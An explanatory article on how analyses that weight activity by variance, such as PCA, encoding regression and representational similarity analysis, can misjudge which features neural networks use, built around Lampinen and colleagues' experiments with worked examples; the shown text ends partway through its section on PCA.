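# How uneven feature representation distorts conclusions from PCA, regression and representational similarity analysis

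## What do researchers infer from a system's internal activity, and what do they assume?

Representational analysis is the study of a brain or an artificial neural network through its internal activity. A neuroscientist records the firing of neurons, or the blood-flow signal from small volumes of tissue (voxels), while an animal or a person looks at pictures. A machine-learning researcher records the values of a network's units while it processes an input. Both look for structure in these recordings and use it to infer what the system does with its inputs, and how. The two fields share most of their methods, and most of these methods give more weight to larger signals. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this weighting on networks whose tasks they had designed, and found that the size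 of a signal can be a poor guide to how the network uses it.

### Representation, feature and computation

One of their illustrations is a network that reads a sentence and has two separate outputs, one for whether the sentence contains the word "cake" and one for whether it is grammatical. The sentence enters as numbers and passes through several layers of units, where each unit has some level of activity. The pattern of activity that an input produces across the units of a layer, or across the neurons of a brain area, is its **representation** there. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat this pattern as a point in a space with one axis for each unit, so in a layer of a thousand units, each sentence is a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

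A **feature** is a property of the input, defined as a function of it. For example, "contains the word cake" is a function that returns 1 for sentences with that word and 0 for the rest, whether or not any unit in a network tracks it. **Computation** here means the input-output mapping that a system carries out, described in terms of features. If a network correctly reports whether the word appears in sentences that were absent from its training, it computes that feature.

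The **computational role** of a feature is what it contributes to the output once the network has computed its value. Detecting a word is much easier than judging grammar, but the two features have the same role in this network because each determines exactly one answer. Lampinen and colleagues also made the features in their datasets statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the value of the other, and a network cannot use one as a substitute for the other. They concede that their definition is a convention and that one could reasonably count a feature's difficulty as part of its role, but they think changing the definition would not change the results.

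This boundary comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for analysing an information-processing system. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) frames it, its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure, including its representations and intermediate steps. The implementational level concerns the physical machinery.

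A system that reports whether the sum of four bits is odd could count the ones and then check whether the count is odd. It could also split the bits into two pairs, check whether each pair's sum is odd, and combine the two results. Both procedures give the same answer for every input, so they are identical at the computational level, but only the first forms a count between 0 and 4. Either could run on silicon or on neurons. Researchers who analyse representations start from recorded activity and try to infer the algorithm, and sometimes the computation.

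### Variance explained

Activity differs from one input to the next, and variance measures by how much. The total variance of a representation is the average squared distance between the individual patterns and the mean pattern, which equals the sum of the variances of the single units. To find how much of it goes with a feature, researchers fit a regression that predicts the activity of every unit from the feature's value. For a feature with two values, the best prediction is simply the average pattern for each value. Whatever variation remains around the predictions is the residual variance, and the **variance explained** by the feature is

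R² = 1 − (residual variance / total variance).

Written out, with φ(I) for the representation of input I, φ̄ for the mean representation, φ̂(I) for the prediction from the feature's value and E for the average over inputs:

R² = 1 − E‖φ(I) − φ̂(I)‖² / E‖φ(I) − φ̄‖².

An R² of 1 means that the feature's value completely determines the pattern, and an R² of 0 means that knowing the value does not help predict the pattern. Lampinen and colleagues fit the regression on one set of inputs and calculate R² on another, so R² can fall below zero when the fit does not generalize to the new inputs. If two features were correlated, both regressions could count the same variance, but using independent features avoids this.

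This regression predicts the activity from the feature, so a low R² means that most of the activity varies for other reasons. The feature may still be easy to read from the activity. When two features play the same role in the output but explain different amounts of variance, the difference is a **representation bias**.

### Four methods and the conclusions researchers draw from them

*Principal component analysis (PCA)* takes a table with a row for each stimulus or moment in time and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean, it finds the direction in activity space along which the patterns vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each (Wu and Pillow, 2025, *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*).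 According to *From Signals to Trajectories* (Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues, 2026), about five to seven components often account for 80 to 90 per cent of the variance, even in recordings with very many channels. Researchers commonly plot the first two or three components and interpret clusters or paths in the plot as the way the system organises its task.

*Encoding regression* predicts the response of each neuron or voxel from a description of the stimuli. The description may be a list of features or the unit activities of an artificial network that has processed the same stimuli; *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* describes how researchers use the latter to link brains to AI models. Researchers score the accuracy of the predictions on data kept out of the fitting, then compare the score with a **noise ceiling**, the best score they expect any model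 to reach given the noise in the data. They often estimate this ceiling by predicting one subject's data from another's. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, argue that an encoding model of a sensory area can serve as a model of the brain's computation because both run from stimulus to response. A score near the ceiling then counts in favour of the theory that the model embodies.

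*Decoding regression* works in the opposite direction, estimating a feature's value from the system's activity. AI researchers call such a decoder a probe, or a linear probe if it only takes weighted sums. Successful decoding shows that the information is present in a format simple enough for a downstream neuron to extract. But a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog would work even on the retina, where any two pictures produce different activity, so Kriegeskorte and Douglas ask for tests on new cats and new dogs before researchers claim that the activity encodes the categories. Even then, they write, decoding reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation". According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the main criticism of the method is that the decoded feature may have no causal connection to the system's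 function.

*Representational similarity analysis (RSA)* compares two systems. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because nobody knows which unit of a network to match with which voxel of a brain. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems and, within each system, measures the distance between the representations of every pair of stimuli. Six stimuli give fifteen distances. Each system's distances form a table called a **representational dissimilarity matrix** (RDM), and the correlation between the two tables is the similarity score. According to Kriegeskorte and Kievit, an RDM shows which distinctions between stimuli a code preserves and which it loses. Researchers infer from a high correlation that the two systems draw much the same distinctions. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a similar method that uses inner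 products between the centred patterns instead of distances.

### Variance as a sign of importance

Researchers need an assumption to infer what a system computes from the outputs of PCA, regression or representational similarity analysis. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that many analyses assume the variance a signal carries is a good indication of its importance to the system.

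The assumption that larger signals matter more is explicit in PCA, where variance determines the order of the components and researchers usually discard the later ones. Encoding scores that pool variance across a whole population have a similar bias, since a model that predicts the large signals and misses the small ones still scores well. In RSA, the assumption is built into the distance measure. With squared Euclidean distances, each direction in activity space contributes in proportion to its variance. Decoding is less exposed because a probe targets one feature at a time and can amplify a weak signal. But researchers have to choose the feature first, so they won't probe for one they haven't thought of.

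Researchers have decent reasons to assume that the activity with the most variance matters most. Recordings contain noise, as does much of the activity in a network's layers, so researchers need some way to set it aside. Lampinen and colleagues accept this, and warn that ignoring variance altogether would introduce a large bias of its own. Practitioners also recognise the assumption's limits. Hadid and colleagues caution that the components with the most variance are not necessarily the most relevant to a task or to behaviour. Wu and Pillow describe "private dimensions" of activity in one brain region that have no effect on the region it communicates with, and this activity can be large under their definition.

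### A two-feature example

A small invented representation makes it possible to check the assumption by hand. Let *e* (for easy) and *h* (for hard) be two independent features, each equal to −1 for half the inputs and +1 for the other half. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be three further independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, which the output ignores. Each of the five has its own direction in activity space, u₁ to u₅, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. A direction need not coincide with a single unit and may run across hundreds of them. The representation is

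r = √50·e·u₁ + √5·h·u₂ + √15·(z₁·u₃ + z₂·u₄ + z₃·u₅).

Since *e* has variance 1, the term √50·*e* has variance 50. The term for *h* has variance 5, and the three ignored directions have variance 15 each, so the total variance is 100. Knowing *e* leaves a residual variance of 50, so its R² is 1 − 50/100 = 0.50. Knowing *h* leaves 95, so its R² is 0.05.

The proportions follow those in a trained network that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, where the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one explained around 5 per cent. The ignored directions are also realistic, because that network had only two outputs. Each was a weighted sum of the layer's activity, so together they could respond to at most two directions.

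Now let the system read out its two features. A linear readout projects r onto a direction and rescales the result:

- for *e*: (u₁ · r) / √50 = e
- for *h*: (u₂ · r) / √5 = h

Because the five directions are at right angles, projecting onto one removes the terms along the others, so the readout recovers both features exactly for every input. Only the weights differ. The readout multiplies the first projection by about 0.14 and the second by about 0.45, and a network can learn the larger multiplier in ordinary training. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell that one feature carried ten times the variance of the other.

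The recovery is exact because the example contains no noise along u₁ and u₂. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 were added along each direction, and the readout used the sign of each projection, it would get *h* wrong for about 1.3 per cent of inputs, because the noise has to exceed only √5 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations to push the projection across zero. For *e* it would have to exceed 7.1, which practically never happens. Low variance therefore does make a feature more vulnerable to noise. This matters more in a brain, where neurons are noisy, than in an artificial network that produces the same activity each time it receives the same input.

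### When does activity represent a feature?

So far "representation" has meant only a pattern of activity. Saying that a pattern represents something in particular is a stronger claim, and researchers disagree about how much stronger. In her talk *What are representations for?* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao distinguished at least four notions of representation, including activity that merely varies with something of interest and anything whose functional role is to stand for it. Favela and Machery (2024) report in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”* that surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers readily accept that brain activity "responds" to a stimulus or "carries information", but are on average unsure whether to describe it in terms of representation.

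Lampinen and colleagues, like a number of neuroscientists and philosophers, take the pragmatic view that activity represents a feature if researchers can reliably decode the feature from it and if changing the activity changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Testing the second condition requires a **causal intervention**, in which researchers alter the internal activity and observe the output.

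Both features in the example pass the pragmatic test, and the readout already decodes them. For an input with e = +1, subtracting 2√50 ≈ 14.1 along u₁ changes the answer for *e* to −1 and leaves the answer for *h* unchanged. For an input with h = +1, subtracting 2√5 ≈ 4.5 along u₂ does the same for *h*. Now suppose z₁, which varies along u₃, is a property of the input such as the brightness of a picture. A probe would decode it without error, and it has three times the variance of *h*. Yet no change along u₃, however large, alters either answer, so on the pragmatic view this activity does not represent brightness for the system.

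## Do neural networks represent equally used features unequally, and why?

In the two-feature example, the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one by construction. Lampinen and colleagues found a difference of about that size in ordinarily trained networks, although the task didn't require it.

### The main experiment

They trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the whole layer below and passes it through a nonlinear function. It had four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and one output for each of two features. The inputs were strings of bits, 32 of them according to the paper's main text and 64 according to its appendix. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the sum of four other bits modulo 2:

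- easy = A
- hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

All other bits were random, and the network had to learn to ignore them.

A single weighted sum of the input bits can compute the easy feature, A, but not whether a sum of bits is odd, so the hard feature needs at least one layer of nonlinear units between input and output. It also takes more training steps and more examples to learn. Lampinen and colleagues copied the easy bit onto four input units so that both features depended on the same number of inputs. This widened the gap slightly, but the result was much the same with a single easy input.

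The networks learned from 4,096 examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the error would change with each weight and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. The networks reached perfect accuracy for both features on new inputs.

In the last hidden layer, the network is only one weighted sum away from outputting either feature. Yet Lampinen and colleagues report in their 2025 perspective that the easy feature explains over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer, while the hard one explains only around 5 per cent. The two-feature example uses these proportions. Neither feature explains the other 40 per cent or so.

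The result holds across different network designs. The gap grew with depth but changed little with width. Switching to a smoother activation function (tanh) narrowed it slightly.

### Earlier experiments made features compete

Researchers already knew that networks favour simple features, but mostly from experiments in which several features predicted the same label. In these experiments, a network can predict the label well from one feature and neglect the others.

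In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. The networks still classified perfectly when the photographs were scrambled, but fell to about chance when the digits were. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes the spectra of networks trained on the same dataset, treating the top ranks as the most important features, and reports that the networks do generally pick up information from the photographs. The findings may be compatible, since a network can carry information that its output doesn't depend on.

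Networks can rely more on a simple feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on a label that a hard feature predicted correctly 90 per cent of the time. The hard feature was an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. They varied how accurately an easy feature predicted the same label. At 80 per cent accuracy, the networks already relied more on the easy feature. A probe could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that used it.

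*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of choice as a trade-off between the length of the rule's description and the length needed to describe the data that the rule leaves unexplained. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it is favored only when there is enough data for its better predictions to make up for the extra length. The theory therefore predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the networks' feature choices followed the same path as those of an optimal compressor.

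Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave each of two independent features its own output, so the features did not compete to determine a single output. Any remaining imbalance in how the network represents them is between two features that it needs to compute and does compute.

### The easy feature keeps growing

The easy feature has an advantage even before training. A linear probe on the last hidden layer of an untrained network reads it with at least 98 per cent accuracy on new inputs, because random weights preserve much of the information in the input. During training, the network learns to output the easy feature almost at once but takes far longer to learn the hard one.

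The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network's accuracy on that feature had reached its ceiling, and it grew most while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Lampinen and colleagues divided the variance at every moment by the total at the end of training, so a shrinking total cannot explain the rise. They suggest some "cooperative pressure" between the features but leave the mechanism open.

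Single-unit responses hint at why the representation is unequal. In one run, Lampinen and colleagues followed all 64 units of the last hidden layer through training. The units that ended with the most variance from the hard feature had started with the most from the easy feature, and their easy signal grew as they acquired the hard one. Most of them still varied more with the easy feature at the end. Only some of the units that first responded to the easy feature came to respond to the hard one at all. A few other units, which began with at least as much signal about the hard feature's inputs, became more selective for the hard feature.

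Perhaps gradient descent builds the hard feature onto units that already have a strong influence on the output, and strengthens everything those units carry in the process. One run is too little to establish this, but it is enough to show a practical problem. A researcher who labels each unit by the feature that drives it most would assign many of the units that carry the hard feature to the easy one.

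Lampinen and colleagues also found that harder features are concentrated in fewer units. When they rescaled every unit to the same variance and trained a probe for each feature, the probes for harder features spread their weights less evenly.

The effects add up when a network has more than two outputs. The same researchers trained networks on four features at a time, drawn from five levels of difficulty. Adding easy features reduced the variance of the others, and adding hard features increased the variance of simpler ones. However, the training sets were small, and the networks learned the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were linear. Incomplete learning may therefore explain part of that feature's low variance in the other mixtures.

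### Does learning a feature first give it more variance?

A network learns the easy feature first, so the imbalance could arise because that feature is simpler or because it is learned earlier. Lampinen and colleagues separated these explanations by training some networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had mastered it, then adding the easy feature.

Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still ended up with more variance. The hard feature held more at first, and the easy one quickly overtook it once the second stage of training began. Training the easy feature first gave almost the same result as training both together, as one would expect if the network learns the easy feature first anyway.

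So the order in which a network learns features accounts for part of the imbalance in how it represents them. Two networks that give the same answers can therefore differ internally if they learned the same features in a different order.

### Why do networks learn simple features first?

The smallest network with a hidden unit shows how some relations come to be learned before others. Let the input x have variance 1, let the hidden unit multiply it by a, and let the output multiply the result by b. The output is then abx. If the correct answer is sx, the average error is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). Suppose that a and b start out equal and small, and write p for their product. Then

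dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

While p is close to zero, it changes very slowly, growing roughly in proportion to e^(2st). The time it needs to become noticeable is therefore proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor, so a relation of strength 3 appears in about a third of the time that a relation of strength 1 takes. Training starts near a saddle point, where progress almost stops even though the error could still fall.

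Larger networks whose units only take weighted sums behave similarly. They learn the components of a task one after another, and according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), they must escape a saddle point for each, which takes time proportional to 1/s. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to a general class of networks that includes convolutional and attention-based ones. In their theory, a solution is simple if a network can express it with few hidden units. For example, a network needs only one hidden unit to pass on one bit, but several to tell whether a sum of four bits is odd.

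The hard feature has a further disadvantage, which is that knowing any one, two or three of the four bits doesn't help predict the answer. For example, exactly half of the inputs with W = 1 have an odd sum. A network therefore gets useful feedback only from combinations of all four bits. The review *Position* (2026) describes evidence that networks first learn differences between the averages of two classes, then differences in how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complex patterns. Inputs with odd and even sums have the same averages and the same pairwise relationships, so on this account the network should learn to distinguish them late.

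*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures this kind of difficulty by the *leap*, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to combine at once before it gets any further feedback. The paper's main conjecture is that learning time grows like d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. A single bit has a leap of 1 and the four-bit sum has a leap of 4, so their learning times would grow like d² and d⁴. The ratio of d⁴ to d² is about 1,000 for 32 inputs and 4,000 for 64. These figures leave out constants, so they do not predict actual numbers of training steps. The proof covers only two-layer networks, a particular class of functions and Gaussian inputs.

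The theory has other gaps. Most of the results on saddle-to-saddle movement assume small initial weights. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has proved that this movement continues through all of training, especially in deeper networks. The theory does fit Lampinen and colleagues' observation that smaller initial weights produced somewhat larger imbalances.

The order also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the recent optimizer Muon. In linear networks, this method avoids the saddle points and learns all components at once, finishing the weaker ones first. If being learned early contributes to a feature's variance, networks trained with Muon might show a smaller imbalance. The 2024 experiments predate Muon, so they did not test this.

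*Position* also raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur often in their training data, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature or in the data people collect. The main experiment avoids this confound because its two features were equally frequent.

### Two ways to compute XOR

The second cause concerns how a network can compute a nonlinear feature. XOR, the two-bit version of the hard feature, is true when exactly one of X and Y is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it in at least two ways:

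| X | Y | XOR | OR | AND | X and not Y | Y and not X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A network with the units OR and AND computes XOR as OR − AND, and one with the units "X and not Y" and "Y and not X" computes it as their sum. Both networks are right for every input.

The (OR, AND) code gives the inputs 01 and 10 the same pattern, (1, 0), so it loses the information about which bit is on, but it distinguishes 00 from 11. The other code gives 00 and 11 the same pattern, (0, 0), but distinguishes 01 from 10. Since each code merges a pair of inputs that the other distinguishes, no transformation, linear or nonlinear, can turn one into the other. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues say that all natural ways of representing a linear feature are the same up to a linear transformation.

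The variance explained by XOR can be worked out for these codes. Suppose all four inputs are equally likely. In the (OR, AND) code, OR is on for three inputs out of four and AND for one, so each unit has variance 3/16 and the total is 3/8. When XOR is 1, both inputs give (1, 0), and knowing the feature predicts the pattern exactly. When XOR is 0, the patterns are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the best prediction is the midpoint (½, ½), and the squared distance to either is ½. Averaged over all inputs, the residual variance is ¼, so

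R² = 1 − (1/4)/(3/8) = 1/3.

The other code gives the same figure. XOR explains only a third of the variance in a layer that computes only XOR, and does so perfectly, whereas a single bit explains all the variance in a unit that copies it.

The difference grows with more bits. For example, four units could turn on when the sum of W, X, Y and Z is at least 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. Adding the first and third units and subtracting the second and fourth gives the sum modulo 2 for every input. By the same calculation, the total variance is 140/256. The hard feature explains 20/256, which is one seventh of the total. Trained networks need not use this code, but it shows that a feature can have a low R² because of the steps a system takes to compute it, as well as because the system gives it little activity.

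### Counting every way of encoding the hard feature

To capture these other patterns, Lampinen and colleagues changed the regression. They gave each possible combination of the hard feature's input values its own indicator variable, sixteen in the case of four bits, and predicted the network's activity from these indicators. The prediction for each combination is the average activity for that combination, so the regression captures any function of the four bits, whichever code the network uses. For both XOR codes above, the corresponding regression on four combinations would give an R² of 1. The easy feature doesn't need this change because its value fully specifies its input.

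They applied this regression to networks with a range of hard features, and combined it with the change in training order:

| Training | Easy feature against the hard feature's value | Easy feature against all patterns of the hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
| Hard feature first | Smaller gap, easy feature ahead | No gap, or a slight lead for the hard inputs |

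The gap closes only when the hard feature comes first in training and the regression also accounts for every pattern of its inputs. The authors think learning order and the variety of codes together explain most of the imbalance.

Learning order is better supported than codes as an explanation for unequal representation. When both features were trained together, the easy feature still explained much more variance than the hard one, even under a measure that favors the hard one. That measure counts any variation associated with W, X, Y or Z, including variation the network never uses to compute their sum. Before training, W, X, Y and Z already explained more variance than the easy feature did, although the network could not yet compute the hard feature. The amount by which this measure narrows the gap is therefore an upper limit on how much activity serves the hard feature.

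If a network encodes a nonlinear mixture of the hard inputs and irrelevant bits, a regression on the hard inputs alone cannot capture that mixture. The method also requires a complete list of the relevant inputs. Researchers have this list for a network trained on an invented task, but not for a language model or a brain.

### Frequency, position and the number of answers

A feature's frequency, as well as its difficulty, affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind had the value 1 in half of the examples, and the other in 10 per cent. The networks mastered all four, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. The researchers' explanation is that common features in effect get more updates during training, so the networks learn them earlier.

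Some of the difference in variance between rare and common features would arise without any effect of learning. If a feature is present in a proportion p of the inputs and shifts the activity by a distance D when present, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)D². This is 0.25D² for p = 0.5 and 0.09D² for p = 0.1, so the rarer feature contributes only 36 per cent as much variance even though it moves the activity just as far. The difference matters just as much to someone analysing the activity, but lower variance is weak evidence that the network responds less strongly to a feature.

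In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, a feature's position in the output affects how much variance it explains. The researchers used transformers with an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that produces the answers one at a time. The network received a string of letters and had to classify eight parts of it, in an order that varied across 128 datasets. Features reported earlier explained more variance in the decoder's last layer, but position had little effect in the encoder.

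The number of possible answers also affects how much variance a feature explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to make several judgements about English sentences from a simple grammar. In the decoder, the identity of a noun explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural, and whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative explained more than whether it was in the present or past tense. Each possible answer has its own output, so the activity must distinguish more cases when a question has more answers.

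### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

Images provide the clearest exception. The researchers trained two kinds of network to report an object's colour, texture and shape, with ten possibilities for each. In ordinary convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, colour explained the most variance. Colour is also the easiest feature, since a network can read it from any pixel of the object. The other networks, ResNets, have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output so that information can bypass the block. ResNets also learned colour first and shape last, but colour explained the most variance only briefly before shape overtook it.

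Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections may favour features that require combining information from a large area. The results from their transformers' encoders, which also have residual connections, are consistent with this. When the input was a string of nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance in the encoder, whereas the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most in the decoder. But adding residual connections to the multilayer perceptrons did not remove their bias towards easy features.

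The shape result also depends on the task. When the ResNets sorted each property into two groups instead of ten, their bias towards shape weakened. When the images contained two further objects that the network had to ignore, colour and texture were represented more strongly than shape. Results were more consistent for tasks where networks judged whether two objects shared a property. In both kinds of network, these relations explained less variance than the properties of a single object, though the differences were very small by the last hidden layer.

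Other studies have also disagreed about which visual features networks prefer. Geirhos and colleagues gave networks images with conflicting cues, and the results suggested that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of setting them against each other, and concluded that the networks have no such inherent bias. Their study examined which cues determine the output and did not measure variance.

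Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, can also reverse the gap. Without dropout, the easy feature accounted for much more variance than the hard one under every optimizer that Lampinen and colleagues tested. With moderate dropout, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance in networks trained with Adam, but the easy feature still accounted for more under plain gradient descent and AdaGrad.

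The reversal appeared only once training was complete. Earlier, when the networks already got the hard feature right on 90 to 95 per cent of new inputs, the easy feature dominated under every optimizer. With dropout, the transformers kept their imbalance even at the end of training. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect large models, which rarely train to full convergence, to resemble the earlier stages. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it on large models.

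### What happens in larger networks?

The most detailed evidence from a realistic network comes from *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024). Lampinen and Hermann are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check. The team trained a 50-layer ResNet to 78.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nobody had specified which features the network should learn, so the team extracted 10,000 directions from its last hidden layer with a method that describes each image as a combination of them.

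They then measured the complexity of each feature by how early in the network it becomes available:

K = 1 − (1/n) · Σ I_ℓ.

Here n is the number of layers and I_ℓ measures how well a linear probe can read the feature from layer ℓ. K is low if probes can read the feature from the first layers onwards, and high if they can read it only at the end. Features for sky, sea and lines were simple, while those for ears, whiskers and insect legs were complex.

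Complex features tended to appear later in training, but there were many exceptions, since the correlation between a feature's complexity and the time when a probe could decode it was close to 0.5. Complex features also tended to contribute less to the network's decisions. This tendency was absent after the first of 90 passes through the data, so the network came to rely on simple features during training.

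Fel and colleagues also found that the most important features became simpler during training, as the network gradually made them available in earlier layers. A feature's complexity therefore depends partly on training, and a feature that is useful enough may become easy for the network to extract.

Lampinen and colleagues cite the study by Fel and colleagues as evidence of similar biases in larger models. The study supports the claim that networks learn simple features earlier. But it measured each feature's contribution to the output, not the variance it explained, and the complex features were on average less important. Lampinen and colleagues' 2024 result was striking because networks represented features unequally even when they mattered equally. ImageNet doesn't control how much each feature matters, so low variance could go together with low importance more often there than in the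 controlled tasks.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) provides newer evidence from language models. It examines why a model may learn a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another. Recall fails when the model's internal activity strongly separates the languages. Building on the 2024 findings, the paper proposes that the strength of this separation depends on how much the language of a text helps the model predict the answer and how easily the model can recognise the language. Its experiments vary the balance of the training data and the way the model splits text into units. Here, representing language strongly harms the model's recall, since the facts are the same in every language.

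*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies a transformer whose task is to complete sentences with the right person's name. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the transformer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The full set of features explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in activity at the end of the sentence. The ten most active features on each input explained 84 per cent, while the ten most selective for names explained 21.2 per cent. All fifteen features linked to names explained 30.7 per cent.

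The features that researchers recognise as relevant to this task therefore make up only 31 per cent of the signal. The model may also use the other 69 per cent, because it has to keep track of much more than names. Neither language study matches features for their role in the output, so the size of the imbalance between equally used features in large models is still unknown.

### Is "bias" the right word?

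One can object that these representations are not biased. The hard feature has less variance because the network learned it later and needs several intermediate patterns to compute it, and both are real differences between the features. These differences also have consequences. In the earlier two-feature example, the easy feature takes a larger change in activity to reverse and tolerates more noise.

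Lampinen and colleagues showed another consequence by training new classifiers on the activity of networks that had mastered both features. The easy and the hard feature predicted the new label equally well, each with some chance of error, which the researchers varied. They then tested the classifiers on data where only one feature predicted the label.

When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became stronger predictors, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy feature. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

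The two-feature example suggests why. Suppose a linear classifier puts a weight w₁ on the direction of *e* and w₂ on the direction of *h*. Its output depends on *e* with strength √50·w₁ and on *h* with strength √5·w₂. If both features are equally useful, the error pushes both strengths in the same direction with equal force g. Gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate √50·g, so the strength of *e* grows at the rate √50·√50·g = 50g. The strength of *h* grows at √5·√5·g = 5g. Starting from zero, the classifier comes to depend on *e* ten times as fast as on *h*. If *e* is a very good predictor, few errors are then left to drive the learning of *h*, but if *e* is a poor predictor, many errors remain and *h* can catch up. This would explain why the preference grew with reliability, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

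Variance thus has a function in a system that keeps learning. Lampinen and colleagues point to a possible parallel in the early visual cortex, which favours horizontal and vertical orientations. Such biases can worsen performance on visual tasks, apparently because learning changes how strongly later stages weight the existing signals while leaving the signals largely unchanged.

In their 2025 perspective, Lampinen and colleagues sympathise with the objection but reply that the researcher's *inferences* are biased whatever one calls the representation. Even when a network computes an easy feature and a hard one without error, an analysis that favours high-variance features will lead a researcher to the easy one and away from the hard one.

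The reply works for questions about what a trained network computes, because there the two features are equal by design and the analysis ranks them unequally. It works less well for questions about what a further stage of learning will pick up, because a method that ignored a feature's variance would predict this less accurately.

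## What does principal component analysis show, and what does it miss?

PCA ranks directions by variance, so features with less variance rank lower, and those below the researcher's cut-off drop out of the analysis.

### The calculation

In a review of methods for studying populations of neurons, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, give the equations behind the procedure. It has four steps:

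1. *Centre.* Subtract the mean pattern r̄ from the pattern r for each input.
2. *Covariance.* For every pair of units i and j, average the product of their centred activities over all inputs: C_ij = E[(r_i − r̄_i)(r_j − r̄_j)].
3. *Eigenvectors.* Find the directions v that the matrix C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The factor λ is the variance along v.
4. *Ordering.* Sort the directions by λ, keep the first k, and describe each input by its projections v · (r − r̄) onto them.

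In the two-feature example, all five quantities average to zero, so the patterns are already centred. The quantities are also independent, so the product of any two different ones averages to zero as well. The covariance matrix is therefore

C = 50·u₁u₁ᵀ + 5·u₂u₂ᵀ + 15·(u₃u₃ᵀ + u₄u₄ᵀ + u₅u₅ᵀ).

Multiplying C by u₁ gives 50·u₁, because u₁ is at right angles to the other four directions. So u₁ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 50. The same step gives an eigenvalue of 5 for u₂ and 15 for each of the other three directions.

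| Component | What varies along it | Variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy feature | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | ignored by the output | 15 | 65% |
| 3 | ignored by the output | 15 | 80% |
| 4 | ignored by the output | 15 | 95% |
| 5 | hard feature | 5 | 100% |

In a plot of the first two components, the easy feature splits the inputs into two groups about 14 units apart. The hard feature does not change the position of any point.

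Keeping four components retains 95 per cent of the variance and leaves

r₄ = √50·e·u₁ + √15·(z₁·u₃ + z₂·u₄ + z₃·u₅).

The readout for the easy feature still returns *e* for every input, but the readout for the hard feature, (u₂ · r₄)/√5, is now always zero. Any rule for turning that zero into an answer is right half the time, so the system has completely lost one of its two outputs.

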